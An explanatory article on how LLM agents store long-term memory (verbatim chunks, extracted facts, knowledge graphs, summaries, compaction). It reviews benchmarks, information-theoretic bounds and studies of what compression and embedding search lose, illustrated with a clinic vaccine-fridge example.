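# What long-term agent memory loses when records are compressed

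## How do agents keep records, and at what points can a record lose something?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses actions, such as searching files, sending messages or running code, and reads the results before choosing the next one. Apart from what it learned in training, the model works only from its context window, the text it reads each time it produces output. An agent that serves the same clinic or codebase for weeks soon generates more text than the window holds, so its builders give it a memory. This is a store outside the window that the agent writes to as it works and reads a small part of when a task requires it.

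A bigger window only postpones the problem. Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, a documentation page for developers who use its Claude models, recommends keeping the active context small because response quality degrades as a conversation grows. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *LongMemEval* on chat histories of about 115,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). GPT-4o answered 87% of questions correctly when it saw only the sessions that held the answer, and 61% when it had to read the whole history. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 74% to 33%. Those models date from 2024, and the size of the drop has surely changed since. But longer contexts still require more computation. Du (2026) points out in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, that the computation in a model's attention mechanism grows with the square of the context's length.

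A record is the original text of what happened (conversation turns, tool outputs, documents, the agent's own actions). In a hypothetical example of what can happen to a record, an agent manages a clinic's vaccines, which must stay between 2 and 8 °C.

- On 2 March a nurse tells the agent that fridge A is at 4 °C, or so the nurse thinks, not having checked.
- On 5 March a sensor in fridge A reads 9 °C, and for that reason the agent moves the stock to fridge B.
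- On 9 March a technician finds that the sensor is faulty and that the fridge was at 4 °C all along. The manager tells the agent to move nothing back until told.
- On 1 April a new delivery arrives, and the agent must decide where to put it.

By April the agent has handled hundreds of other messages. Whatever happened in March can affect its choice only through its memory.

### The kinds of store

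Du writes this dependence as a loop. The agent chooses its action by a = π(x, R(M, x), g), where π is the model, x the newest input, M the memory, R the operation that reads from it and g the current goals. A second operation, U, then produces the next memory, M′ = U(M, x, a, o, r), where o is feedback from the environment and r is any reward signal. The past record enters the first formula only through R(M, x), the part of the memory that reading brings back.

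Memory can also be stored inside a model, in its weights or cached internal states. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates this from external stores, the kind that replace a record with something shorter or more searchable.

The simplest external store is a verbatim store, which keeps the record's original wording. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) uses one that splits conversations into chunks of three turns, each with the speakers' names and a timestamp. Writing to this store requires no LLM calls. To make the chunks searchable, a separate model turns each one into an embedding, which in this case is a list of 1,536 numbers. Texts on similar subjects get similar lists. When a question arrives, the system embeds the question too and ranks the chunks by cosine similarity, q·m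 / (|q||m|), where q and m are the lists for the question and the chunk. It then adds the five highest-ranking chunks to the model's prompt.

The model then receives the text of those chunks, not the numbers. Most databases of this kind, called vector stores, keep the text beside its embedding, and people who describe a memory as "stored as embeddings" usually mean that the system finds it by embeddings. A poor embedding can keep a search from finding a chunk, but it doesn't change the chunk's text. The same chunks can also have a keyword index. Yuan and colleagues tried one using BM25, a standard formula that scores shared words, and also tried combining both searches and having an LLM pick the best results. Embeddings can index any of the shorter forms as well as verbatim text.

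Extracted facts are one such form. An LLM reads a session, writes short statements that should make sense on their own, and compares each with similar statements already in the store, then adds it, updates an old one or skips it. The extraction prompt that Yuan and colleagues used includes the warning "missing a fact means it's lost forever", which is true wherever the designer discards the original record. What counts as a fact depends on instructions that few users see. AWS's *How it works*, the documentation of Amazon's AgentCore Memory service, reproduces its default prompts. The strategy for facts takes in only user and assistant messages, and its prompt limits extraction to the user's. In the clinic, a 9 °C reading that arrived as tool output would not become a fact unless a person mentioned it. Another strategy in the same service, for whole episodes, does use tool results. Google's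 Memory Bank filters by subject instead, keeping only information that matches at least one of its configured topics, according to Google Cloud's *Generate memories*.

A knowledge graph breaks statements down further, into entities joined by labelled relations, such as (fridge A, temperature, 4 °C). *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes StructMem, a system in which an LLM extracts the entities and relations, and a query retrieves the part of the graph around the entities it mentions. Structured stores can handle requests that similarity search cannot, such as one for every failure of a particular service in the past week. But someone has to design the structure in advance, as Du notes.

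An agent keeps a rolling summary in its context, so it doesn't need to search for it. An LLM periodically rewrites the summary to include newer events. AWS gives its model the existing summary and a block of new text, asks for an updated overview, and tells it to compress the overview once it reaches a word limit. The model also writes a more detailed summary of the new block alone. Because the overview has a fixed limit, events from March must fit in the same space as everything that happened later.

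The nurse's message might end up in any of these forms:

| Store | What it might contain after 2 March | How the agent gets it back |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim store | "I think fridge A is at 4 °C, but I haven't checked", with name and date | search by embedding, keywords or both |
| Extracted facts | Fridge A is at 4 °C. | the same kinds of search, over facts |
| Knowledge graph | (fridge A, temperature, 4 °C) | lookup of fridge A and its neighbours |
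| Rolling summary | one clause: fridge A at 4 °C | already in the context |

Any of these formats can preserve doubt. An extractor could have written that a nurse believed the fridge was at 4 °C but had not checked, and a graph could store the same qualification in an extra field. Whether the doubt is kept depends on the prompt, the schema and the model.

Deployed systems often mix these stores. AgentCore Memory keeps immutable, timestamped raw events alongside the long-term entries it extracts from them. In Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, agents store memories as files and work on them with the same tools they use for other files. Where the raw events still exist, an agent can recover a detail missing from the extracted entries, but only if something prompts it to check the raw events.

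### Compaction and consolidation

Systems rewrite records at two points. One is compaction, which happens during a task when the context is nearly full and replaces its contents with a summary. In Anthropic's version, Claude summarizes the older turns, and the developer can keep the most recent ones word for word. The developer can also supply a different summarization prompt if the default summary "drops something a later turn needs". OpenAI starts compaction when the token count crosses a threshold, set at 200,000 in its sample code, and returns an encrypted item that it describes as opaque and not intended for people to interpret. A developer at the clinic could not open that item to check whether it still contained the manager's order, and would have to find out from the agent's behavior.

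Consolidation happens between tasks and produces long-term memory for later sessions to read. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a background job, still a research preview, that reads an existing memory store and 1 to 100 past transcripts, then writes a new store. It merges duplicates and replaces stale or contradicted entries with the latest value. The job leaves the old store untouched, so a developer can compare the two and discard the new one. Under AgentCore's default prompt for facts, the model instead adds a contradicting fact as a separate entry and leaves the old one alone.

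ChatGPT also consolidates its memories. OpenAI's *Dreaming* gives the example of a memory that a user is going to Singapore in July, which the system changes, once the trip is over, to say that the user went to Singapore in July 2026. This keeps the memory from going out of date, but unless the user mentioned the trip again, the system is only inferring from the date that it happened. If the user cancelled without telling ChatGPT, the new memory is false. Users can view a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, though OpenAI says on its help pages that the summary may not include every detail or source that the memory can draw on.

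Timing affects what gets lost. A model that compacts a context during a task can choose what to keep based on that task, but a model that consolidates records has to choose before the tasks that will use them are set.

### Writing, retrieval and use

Suppose that on 1 April the agent moves the old stock back to fridge A, against the manager's order. The order may never have been stored, or an update may have deleted it, which is write-time loss. It may have been in the store, but a search for "where to put a vaccine delivery" returned five entries about temperatures and shelf space instead, which is a retrieval failure. Or it may have been in the prompt and the model ignored or misread it, which is a use failure. The agent makes the same mistake in each case, but the repairs are very different. For example, improving the search won't help if the order isn't in the store.

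Telling these failures apart requires looking inside the store, which Garg and colleagues built their benchmark to do. An LLM judge receives the question, the right answer, everything in the memory and everything the system retrieved. It checks whether any trace of the needed information is in the store, then whether the critical details survived, then whether the entry was retrieved, and finally whether the answering model used it correctly. The four checks yield four labels. Two of them, storage failure and summary failure, describe losses that occur when the record is written. Their example of a summary failure is "I am deathly allergic to peanuts" being shortened to "allergic to peanuts". On 100 examples that people also graded by hand, the judge assigned the right type of error 98.4% of the time.

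Most experiments separate these points of loss less clearly, which affects how to interpret their results. Yuan and colleagues report retrieval failures on 11% to 46% of all questions, depending on the set-up, and failures to use the retrieved material on only 4% to 8%. Their retrieval failures include cases in which the stored entry lacked the necessary detail, and they state that they did not measure write-time loss separately, so these figures cannot show how much of the loss is due to search and how much to writing. With the same embedding search, the retrieval failure rate was 15.8% for verbatim chunks and 21.2% for extracted facts. Verbatim chunks keep the original wording, so part of the gap is probably due to content missing from the extracted facts, though shorter texts may also be harder to match.

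Use failures may be more common than those figures suggest. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, GPT-4o got 13% of questions wrong when it received only the sessions that held the evidence, and about 8% when it first took notes on them. *Mem2ActBench* (2026) tests whether agents can fill in the parameters of a tool call from memory, which is closer to the clinic's problem than answering a question. With stronger memory systems, a smaller share of errors came from missed retrieval and a larger share from evidence that the agent retrieved but did not use, although missed retrieval remained the largest category even for strong systems. The benchmark also has a category for long values that arrive corrupted, for instance cut short or with a wrong character.

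### Decision-relevant properties

Any shortened record omits something, and most omissions are harmless. Du says memory should be a "sufficient statistic" of the history for choosing good actions, meaning a summary that lets an agent choose as well as it could with the full history. A property of the record is decision-relevant if changing or removing it would change the right decision later.

Suppose the clinic's agent finds this summary on 1 April: "Fridge A is at 4 °C; the stock is in fridge B." Both statements are true, but they don't explain why the stock is in fridge B. An agent that reads only this could reasonably decide to put the delivery in fridge A and move the old stock back there too. Moving the old stock would break the manager's order. An agent with the full record would leave the old stock where it is. It would also ask before putting the delivery in fridge A, since the order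 does not cover new deliveries and nobody has reported that the sensor is fixed.

A longer summary is not necessarily safer. If the agent also learns that the stock was moved because of a 9 °C reading from a sensor that turned out to be faulty, moving it back looks even more sensible, because the reason for the move has gone. The order is what changes the decision. The nurse's doubt would have mattered on 3 March, when an agent with a delivery to place should have had someone read the thermometer first, but it no longer matters in April, because the technician has since established the temperature. So whether a property is relevant depends on the decision, and whoever writes the memory usually does not know which decisions will come.

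Checking whether each statement in the summary is true would not reveal the problem. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, warns of a related problem. Consolidation can delete the precise identifier or date that a later action needs while the summary still scores well on aggregate recall. The survey proposes checking each stored item for, among other things, its provenance (which source, time and rewriting produced it) and its authority (what permits it to influence an action). The temperature and the manager's order differ in authority, and a flat list of true sentences may not show that difference.

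### LoCoMo and LongMemEval

Many of the published scores for memory systems, including those of Yuan and colleagues, come from LoCoMo. For *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*, Maharana, Lee and colleagues (2024) had LLMs generate long conversations from invented personas and timelines of events, and people then edited the conversations. Each averages 600 turns and 16,000 tokens, over up to 32 sessions. Researchers now commonly use ten conversations with 1,540 questions. *AMA* (2026) divides these into 841 that need a single piece of information, 282 that combine several, 321 about time and 96 that draw on general knowledge. The full set has 1,986 questions, but the usual count leaves out the adversarial ones (*LycheeMemory V2*, 2026).

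LongMemEval, by Wu and colleagues, has 500 questions about chats between a user and an assistant. It tests whether a system can extract information, combine information from different sessions, reason about time, follow updates, and decline to answer when the history does not contain the answer. Each question has its own history, with the relevant sessions scattered among unrelated ones. The history is about 115,000 tokens long in the S version and 500 sessions, or about 1.5 million tokens, in the M version. The user often reveals the key fact only in passing, for example by asking about car insurance instead of announcing a new car.

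## Why does compression lose anything, and how much does it cost?

Let X be everything an agent has seen, Z the form in which it stores X, and A the correct answer to a question that someone asks later. Petrov, Gusak and colleagues (2026), in *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory*, relate the three with a standard result from information theory, the data processing inequality:

I(A; Z) ≤ I(A; X)

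I(A; X) is the mutual information between A and X, meaning the average number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about A. The inequality holds whenever the system computes Z from X alone. If the clinic's agent rewrites the March messages and drops the date the technician found the fault, no search method or stronger model can recover the date from the rewritten text. The agent would have to get it from outside its memory, for instance by asking the technician.

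The two sides are equal if Z keeps everything in X that bears on A, in which case the smaller store loses no information about A. For deciding whether to move the old stock back, a one-line note of the manager's order is as good as the full March records. Petrov and colleagues, whose company builds structured memory, call the loss from summaries "unavoidable", but the inequality alone doesn't establish that for any particular question.

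A larger store does not always produce better answers either. The inequality describes an ideal reader, and real models tend to answer worse as histories grow longer. *KV-LTM* (Kfir and Kfir, 2026) cites a comparison by Zep, a company that sells a graph-based memory. Zep's system scored 71.2% on LongMemEval-S, against 60.2% for GPT-4o with the full history in its prompt.

The main difficulty is that the agent has to choose Z before it knows the question. Petrov and colleagues point out that the answers often depend on details that seemed minor at the time, such as exact values, units, timestamps, negations and rejected options.

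### Ten facts in four bits

Rate–distortion theory deals with how much error a given amount of storage forces on whoever reads it. The rate is the size of the store and the distortion is the expected loss from using it in place of the original. Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, apply this to agents' notes as well as to the caches inside models. With Q for the question, U for the model that reads the store, ℓ for the loss from a wrong answer and B for the storage budget, the task is to choose the compression that minimizes

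E[ℓ(U(Z, Q), A)], subject to size(Z) ≤ B.

Nobody can compute this expectation when the memory is written, because A doesn't exist yet. Systems instead use a proxy, such as how recent an item is or how high an LLM rates its importance.

A small example shows how much an agent loses by compressing its records before it knows the question. Suppose the clinic has ten fridges, and each has a 50% chance of having a working alarm, independently of the others. The agent inspects all ten but can store only four bits. Later someone asks whether one fridge, chosen at random, has a working alarm.

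If the agent stores the exact state of four alarms and guesses the other six, it will be right 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70% of the time. It can do better by summarizing groups of alarms. It can put nine fridges into three groups of three, use one bit per group to record whether most of the group's alarms work, and use the fourth bit for the tenth fridge's alarm. Each group's bit matches the state of any one alarm in the group 75% of the time, so the agent is right 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 1 = 77.5% of the time overall.

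There is a limit to this. For evenly balanced yes/no facts, an error rate of D requires at least

R(D) = 1 − h(D) bits per fact, where h(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D).

Four bits for ten facts is 0.4 bits per fact, so h(D) = 0.6 and D is about 0.146. No scheme can be right more than about 85% of the time, and schemes come close to 85% only by coding a very long list of facts together. For a single batch of ten the ceiling is about 81%. (Four bits have 16 settings, and each must stand for 64 of the 1,024 possible records on average. Even the 64 records closest to a given set of ten answers differ from it in 1.94 facts on average.)

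If the agent knows beforehand which fridge the question will be about, it needs to store only one bit for 100% accuracy. Otherwise, it needs ten. Colaco and Lahjouji say that not knowing the question adds H(Q) bits, where H(Q) is the entropy of the question, here log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. In this example it adds nine bits, so their formula can't be right in general.

They also derive a lower bound on the error rate, for a question with N possible answers and a budget too small to hold what the question requires:

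P(error) ≥ (H(A | Q) − B − 1) / log₂ N

For yes/no questions, the right-hand side is never above zero, so the bound doesn't rule out any error rate. It is useful for long, exact answers. A six-digit vaccine batch number carries about 20 bits, and if a memory has only four bits for it, the recalled number must be wrong at least 75% of the time. The true figure is close to 100%, since four bits only narrow a million possibilities to 62,500. This fits the general experience that exact strings are harder to compress than the gist of a conversation.

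Average accuracy doesn't measure whether the agent can tell which of its answers are reliable. The majority scheme makes the agent right more often, but it can't tell which of its answers about the nine grouped fridges are wrong. If it stores four exact facts instead, it knows which four fridges it is right about and can send someone to check the others. For vaccines, that probably makes the 70% memory the better one.

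Real records are easier to compress than this example because they contain repetition and some questions are much more likely than others. If 90% of questions were about the same four fridges, storing those four exactly would give 95% accuracy. Choosing a schema, which fixes in advance the fields a store must fill, is a similar bet on which questions will be asked.

The loss ℓ can also measure the quality of decisions. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) gives an exact condition for when different histories can share one memory. For a fixed question, let Δ(h, a) be how much worse action a is than the best action when the true history is h. A set of histories can share a memory with a loss of at most ε if and only if some single action a has Δ(h, a) ≤ ε for every h in the set. Suppose fridge A has a broken sensor in one possible history and is really too warm in another. An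 agent asked where to put a delivery can safely choose fridge B in both cases, so its memory doesn't need to distinguish the two histories for that question, but it does if the question is whether to buy a new fridge.

Finding the best way to merge histories is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Similar wording is also a poor guide to which histories to merge. On LoCoMo, the similarity of two descriptions barely predicted whether the evidence was compatible (a rank correlation of 0.103). The paper's own system, DeMem, recovered 83% of the relevant evidence, against 66% for retrieval by description with the same budget at answer time. But DeMem receives the question before it selects a memory state, and its budget doesn't cover offline storage, so it doesn't have to make that choice when the memory is written.

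### Changing only the stored form

Comparisons between memory products rarely isolate the effect of compression, because the products also differ in their search, answering model and judge. *Fidelity Before Structure* (An, 2026) uses one pipeline and changes only what it stores. The pipeline searches by embedding and by keyword, and a reranking model rescores the best 30 items. GPT-4o then answers from the top 15, and GPT-4o mini marks the answer right or wrong.

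The verbatim store held overlapping chunks of 512 characters, marked with turn numbers and session dates. The other store used a fairly careful form of fact extraction. GPT-4o mini read the conversation 40 turns at a time and wrote short statements labeled by type, such as decisions, to-dos, key facts, events and relationships. Each statement came with a supporting quotation, and a second pass looked for anything the first had missed.

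The verbatim chunks outscored the extracted facts by 43.9% to 28.0% on LoCoMo and by 67.4% to 45.4% on LongMemEval-S. The LoCoMo figures cover 699 questions and exclude the 841 that need only one piece of information, where the gap was about twice as large (82.6% to 49.3%). On the answerable questions in LongMemEval-S, the gap was smallest for facts that changed over time, at 8.3 points, but with only 72 such questions the difference was not statistically significant.

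The same 699 LoCoMo questions give a rough scale for other kinds of memory:

| What the model had to work from | Correct |
|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 59.9% |
| Verbatim chunks | 43.9% |
| Verbatim chunks and extracted facts together | 42.5% |
| Extracted facts | 28.0% |
| GraphRAG, at the best of nine settings | 13.0% |
| Rolling summary plus the last five turns | 5.7% |
| The last five turns only | 5.0% |
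| Nothing | 2.3% |

GraphRAG is Microsoft's system for building a graph of entities from a document collection and summarizing its clusters. It wasn't designed for conversations, and in this test it ran with the weaker GPT-4o mini, although chunks still scored 41.9% with that model. The rolling summary did barely better than the last five turns alone. It had no search, so anything it omitted could not be retrieved.

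An checked six other explanations for the gap between chunks and facts. The facts had a graph linking related items and the chunks didn't, but adding the same graph to the chunks made no real difference (43.1%). Chunks that didn't overlap scored 42.8%. Fifteen chunks contain nearly twice as much text as fifteen facts, so An also let GPT-4o read up to 60 facts, but their score rose only to 29.2%. Searching by embedding alone, which removes any advantage from shared keywords, gave 41.8% for chunks and 27.5% for facts. Running the extractor once per session instead of once per 40 turns gave 29.2%.

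The sixth check is the most informative because it separates the size of the stored pieces from their wording. It stored verbatim text in pieces about as short as the extracted facts, with GPT-4o mini answering. When prompts were as long as those with full-size chunks, the short verbatim pieces scored 36.2% and the chunks 42.8%, so 6.6 points of the 16.3-point gap in that batch came from cutting the text small. The other 9.7 points separate the short verbatim pieces from the extracted facts. They are mostly due to lost content, but the prompts in that comparison also differed in length. In the cleanest comparison, with short pieces and similar prompt lengths on both sides, verbatim text scored 32.2% and the extracted facts 26.5%, a gap of 5.7 points. A fair estimate of the accuracy lost to rewriting in this check is therefore between 6 and 10 points.

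The gap also depends on the rest of the pipeline. In a simpler set-up that used a different embedding model, retrieved 15 items from each store and did no reranking, chunks scored 47.1% and facts 42.5%. Verbatim text scored higher in every version of the comparison on answerable LoCoMo questions, but its lead ranged from about 5 points to more than 30.

### What the extractor left out

If lost content causes the errors, removing content from the chunks should cause them too. When An deleted a random share of the tokens in every chunk and changed nothing else, accuracy fell from 43.9% with all the tokens to 35.5% with 80% of them, 23.9% with 60%, 14.6% with 40%, and 9.0% with 20%.

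Random deletion is about the worst way to shorten a text, though. SeCom, a memory system that divides conversations by topic, uses a compressor that tries to remove only uninformative words. Its segments scored 47.4% at full length, 46.9% with a quarter of the tokens removed, and 36.9% with half removed. Conversation evidently contains some padding that a good compressor can remove with almost no loss.

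The mixed store in the table indicates that the loss came from discarding the text, since having the extracted facts did little harm. This store kept the same kind of facts alongside the chunks, and it scored within 1.4 points of chunks alone on LoCoMo and within 2.8 points on LongMemEval-S. Neither difference was statistically significant.

An also examined what the store held for questions that the pipeline answered correctly with chunks but incorrectly with facts. For 58 of these questions, a single turn of the original conversation contained all the words of the answer. For 17 of the 58 (29%), no stored item contained those words. For another 23 (40%), the words survived only because one field of the store happened to copy some surrounding text. For example, the extractor never recorded as a fact that a speaker called Caroline is single, but the copied text included it. For the remaining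 18 (31%), an extracted fact contained the words, but the system still answered incorrectly.

Matching words can miss a paraphrase, so An repeated the test with an LLM judge. The judge assessed the ten extracted facts and ten passages of copied text most similar to each question and its answer. Of the 42 questions on which the judge proved reliable and the answer came from one turn, it found a sufficient extracted fact for 2, a sufficient copied passage for 11, and nothing sufficient for the other 29. It would have missed a sufficient entry ranked below the top ten, but most of the loss seems to have happened when the memory entries were written. The extractor tended to miss feelings, casual references to dates, things that speakers implied without stating, and negations, which it sometimes turned into their opposites.

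In a test on three of the ten conversations, extracting the facts with GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o mini barely changed accuracy (30.3% against 29.7%). Fact extraction also did worse than verbatim storage when An tested a real product, the official version of Mem0, a popular fact-extracting memory package. On 1,540 LoCoMo questions with GPT-4o, Mem0 scored 54.7%, against 69.9% for verbatim chunks and 74.4% for the full conversation.

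At OpenAI's prices in May 2026, answering the 699 questions cost less with extracted facts ($2.33) than with chunks ($3.84), mostly because the facts made for shorter prompts. But facts also produced fewer correct answers, so the cost per thousand correct answers was nearly the same, at $11.90 with facts and $12.50 with chunks. If GPT-4o mini answers the questions, facts cost more than chunks ($0.27 against $0.23), because extraction then makes up about half the bill. An agent that consults the same memory many more times would spread the cost of extraction over more questions. Cost per correct answer also leaves out any harm from wrong answers, which could be serious in a clinic.

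### When extracted facts do better

LoCoMo has 446 questions that the conversation can't answer, and the right response is to say so. The pipeline did this for 15.0% of them with facts and 6.5% with chunks. Both rates are poor, but the difference is statistically significant. An's explanation is that verbatim search nearly always finds something that looks relevant, and the model then asserts it. If asked for the temperature of a fridge that nobody measured, an agent with chunks may report a reading for the fridge beside it. A sparser store more often returns nothing that could pass for an answer.

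This is hard to fix. In one attempt, GPT-4o mini first checked whether the retrieved chunks contained the answer, and refused if they didn't. Correct refusals rose from 10.8% to 59.4%, but accuracy on the answerable questions fell from 44.6% to 25.6%. On LongMemEval-S, there was no clear difference in refusals between chunks and facts, though it has only 30 unanswerable questions.

The fact store also did best on an artificial test that An designed to suit it. Each planted fact was a single sentence of a type that the extractor looks for, and each question combined two or three of these facts. The fact store passed 81.0% of the time, compared with 55.5% for ordinary chunk retrieval and only about 25% for the main experiment's chunk pipeline. The two chunk systems stored the same chunks, so most of the difference between them must come from how they search. An rightly draws no conclusion from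 the test about which kind of search is best, but the test does show that the extractor worked. When the facts fit the schema and the questions ask for exactly those facts, extraction loses very little. Open conversation doesn't fit the schema in this way, and the advantage disappeared on the LoCoMo and LongMemEval questions that combine several pieces of information.

The experiment covers only one main extraction schema, and most of its results come from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which are now old models. When An used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to answer and Claude Haiku 4.5 to extract, scores rose for both stores and the gap grew to 20.7 points (53.9% against 33.2%). A better answering model apparently gets more out of fuller text. None of the extractors was close to the frontier, so it remains unclear whether one of the strongest current models would extract well enough to close the gap. Both benchmarks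 also consist of chat, with none of the logs and tool outputs that fill a working agent's history.

### Compact text as an index

Other work seems to show that heavy compression loses almost nothing. *Structured Distillation for Personalized Agent Memory* (Lewis, 2026) used 14,340 exchanges between one software developer and a coding agent. Claude Haiku 4.5 reduced each exchange to a sentence or two on what happened, plus one technical detail. The average length fell from 371 tokens to 38, an 11-fold reduction across the collection. Lewis then ran 201 searches over both versions and had LLMs grade the relevance of the results.

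The main measure was mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the first perfectly relevant result. The best search over the short texts used embeddings and scored 0.717, while the best search over the originals used keywords and scored 0.745. The short texts therefore kept 96% of the performance, but this figure compares different search methods. The same exact embedding search scored only 0.638 over the originals, lower than over the short texts. With keyword search, all 20 short-text versions that Lewis tried returned significantly less relevant results than the originals. On average, the short texts kept only 27% of the 15 most distinctive tokens in each exchange, and the losses included error messages, file paths and identifiers.

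Lewis's results are compatible with An's because the system uses the short texts only to find the right exchange, then returns the original. The results would conflict if Lewis had asked a model to answer from the 38 tokens. A few words can be enough to locate a conversation without containing what the reader needs from it. Lewis also suggests that an agent could carry the short texts as its working memory and look up the originals when necessary. That is a much bigger claim, because the agent would have to notice that something was missing. Lewis says that having agents work from the short texts alone has not yet been tested.

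The search scores call for some caution because the LLM graders agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance would produce, and all the data came from one person. The graders also saw originals cut off at 1,500 characters, which may have made the full texts look worse.

EMem, a system by Zhou and Han, is a harder case for An. It breaks conversations into short, nearly verbatim statements, and Zhou and Han report a score of 78.0% on LoCoMo. An rebuilt these statements inside the fixed pipeline, where they scored 36.5%, against 47.4% for chunks and 30.2% for ordinary extracted facts in the same batch. An takes this as a sign that accuracy falls steadily as the stored text departs from the original. But the statements are also very short, and in the earlier check, cutting verbatim text into short pieces lowered the score by 6.6 points, so length may account for more than half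 of EMem's 11-point gap with chunks. EMem also uses an LLM to filter its search results, which An's pipeline left out, so the experiment doesn't show that the complete system would score below chunks. The two sets of results are compatible if near-verbatim statements lose little content but need a search designed for small pieces.

Wu and colleagues separated finding from storing more directly when they built LongMemEval. They call the text that a search compares with the question a key, and the text that it returns a value. In most simple systems, the same text serves as both. Overall accuracy fell when they used extracted facts as values in place of the conversation, which Kfir and Kfir note that Wu and colleagues attributed to lost information. The best values were single rounds, meaning one user message with the assistant's reply. When they instead added the extracted facts to the keys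 and still returned the original round, both retrieval and answers improved. In the clinic, a fact such as "fridge A is at 4 °C" could help a search find the nurse's message, and the agent would then read that the nurse hadn't checked.

Wu and colleagues' results differ from An's on one point, questions that combine several sessions. Wu and colleagues found that using facts as values helped on these questions, even though it hurt overall, whereas An's facts scored 34.7% and the chunks 62.8%. Short facts let a model see evidence from more sessions at once, which would explain the benefit Wu and colleagues saw. But giving GPT-4o up to 60 of An's facts raised their score only to 36.4%, so a lack of room in the prompt does not explain the low score. The difference may come from the extractors, since one worked on single rounds and the other on batches of 40 turns. Shorter passages may make it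 easier to catch details mentioned in passing, but nobody has yet run both extractors in the same pipeline to test this.

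## What does an embedding keep, and what does similarity search miss?

Whether a memory stores full text or short facts, most systems search it by embedding. An embedding model splits a text into tokens and computes a list of numbers for each one, taking the surrounding tokens into account. It then has to turn these lists into one. Killingback, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval*, use a common method, which resizes each list and takes the average:

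e = (1/n) Σ (W hᵢ + b)

Here hᵢ is the list for token i, n is the number of tokens, and W and b are learned weights. In a 200-token passage, a single token has little direct effect on the average, although it can change the lists of its neighbors.

Training determines which texts an embedding model places close together. The model gets a query, a passage that answers it and several other passages, and training raises the score of the right passage relative to the rest. This teaches the model what kind of text answers a question, but not whether the answer is still true.

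Suppose the clinic's agent searches its memory for "What is the temperature in fridge A?" To keep the arithmetic short, let each embedding have three numbers, all invented, with q = (4, 1, 0) for the question. The search ranks memories by cosine similarity, q·m / (|q||m|):

| Memory | m | q·m | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor: fridge A reads 9 °C | (5, 1, 1) | 21 | 0.98 |
| Nurse: I think fridge A is at 4 °C, but I haven't checked | (4, 1, 1) | 17 | 0.97 |
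| Technician: the sensor is faulty, and the fridge was at 4 °C all along | (3, 1, 3) | 13 | 0.72 |
| Manager: move nothing back until told | (1, 4, 0) | 8 | 0.47 |

If the system returns two memories, the agent gets a false reading and an unchecked guess. The search misses the technician's message because the message is partly about a fault, so its embedding points in a slightly different direction. The similarity formula has no term for the date, the speaker or how sure the speaker was.

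### How much of the text is in the vector?

Similarity search reduces each embedding to a single score, but the embedding contains much more information. Privacy researchers have measured how much by trying to reconstruct texts from their embeddings. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) introduced Vec2Text, a program that guesses the text, embeds the guess, and uses the difference between the two embeddings to improve the guess. After up to 50 rounds, with several candidate guesses kept in each, it recovered 92% of 32-token Wikipedia passages word for word from the embeddings of an open model, GTR-base.

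With an OpenAI embedding model of the time, the program recovered 60.9% of 32-token passages exactly but only 8% of passages that averaged 81 tokens, though it still got most of the individual words in the longer passages right. The embeddings had enough room for the exact text. A token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes at most 15 bits, so 81 tokens need about 1,200 bits, and the model's 1,536 numbers could hold ten times that at 8 bits each. Either the embedding model doesn't encode the exact wording of longer texts or the program can't recover it, so these rates are minimums for what an embedding contains.

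On clinical notes cut to 32 tokens, Vec2Text recovered 89% of full names but only 26% of the notes in full. It did worst on detailed descriptions, including specialized medical terms and events with a clock time. In one note, it changed a nurse's surname from Arntson to Arpson.

In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the 32-token test and got 94%. They used the decoders Morris and colleagues had released, so they confirmed the measurement but did not repeat the training. They also tested passwords, whose meaning gives a decoder little help. From OpenAI's embeddings they recovered 36% of easy passwords (such as sandy13) and 4% of hard ones.

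Newer commercial models have given lower recovery rates. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tested texts of 60 to 80 characters. They recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions, 24.5% of general instructions and 9.8% of code snippets from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, and 31.6%, 18.5% and 7.0% from Mistral's model. This doesn't mean that newer embeddings contain less, because the tests allowed only five rounds of correction, and GTR-base, the source of the 92% result, gave at most 14.8% under those conditions. Elaasar and Lopes also didn't check how often a decoder could guess stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of" without the embedding, or measure the recovery of numbers and names separately.

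Search seems to use only part of what the embedding contains. When Seputis and colleagues rounded embeddings to 8-bit numbers, search quality on five document collections changed by at most 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reconstruction got much worse. On one collection, the overlap between reconstructed and original wording fell from 59 to 19 on a 100-point scale. Search ranking evidently doesn't depend on the small differences that Vec2Text uses to recover exact words. But Vec2Text was trained on unrounded embeddings, so a decoder trained on rounded ones may still be able to recover the wording.

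Embeddings also contain traces of time. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) used US State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019. They subtracted the embeddings of early speeches from those of late ones, then ranked every speech by its cosine similarity to the resulting direction. The ranking was most accurate for speeches by Republican presidents, where its Kendall's τ with the true chronological order was 0.87, meaning that over 93% of pairs were in the right order.

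In a test on daily news, the method could order dates between its examples but failed on dates beyond them. Feuerstein and colleagues acknowledge that it may be detecting changes in topics and vocabulary. Two messages about fridge A, written a week apart in nearly the same words, would differ little in either. An ordinary search also doesn't use this direction, because it compares each memory only with the question.

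### Sets of memories that no query can return

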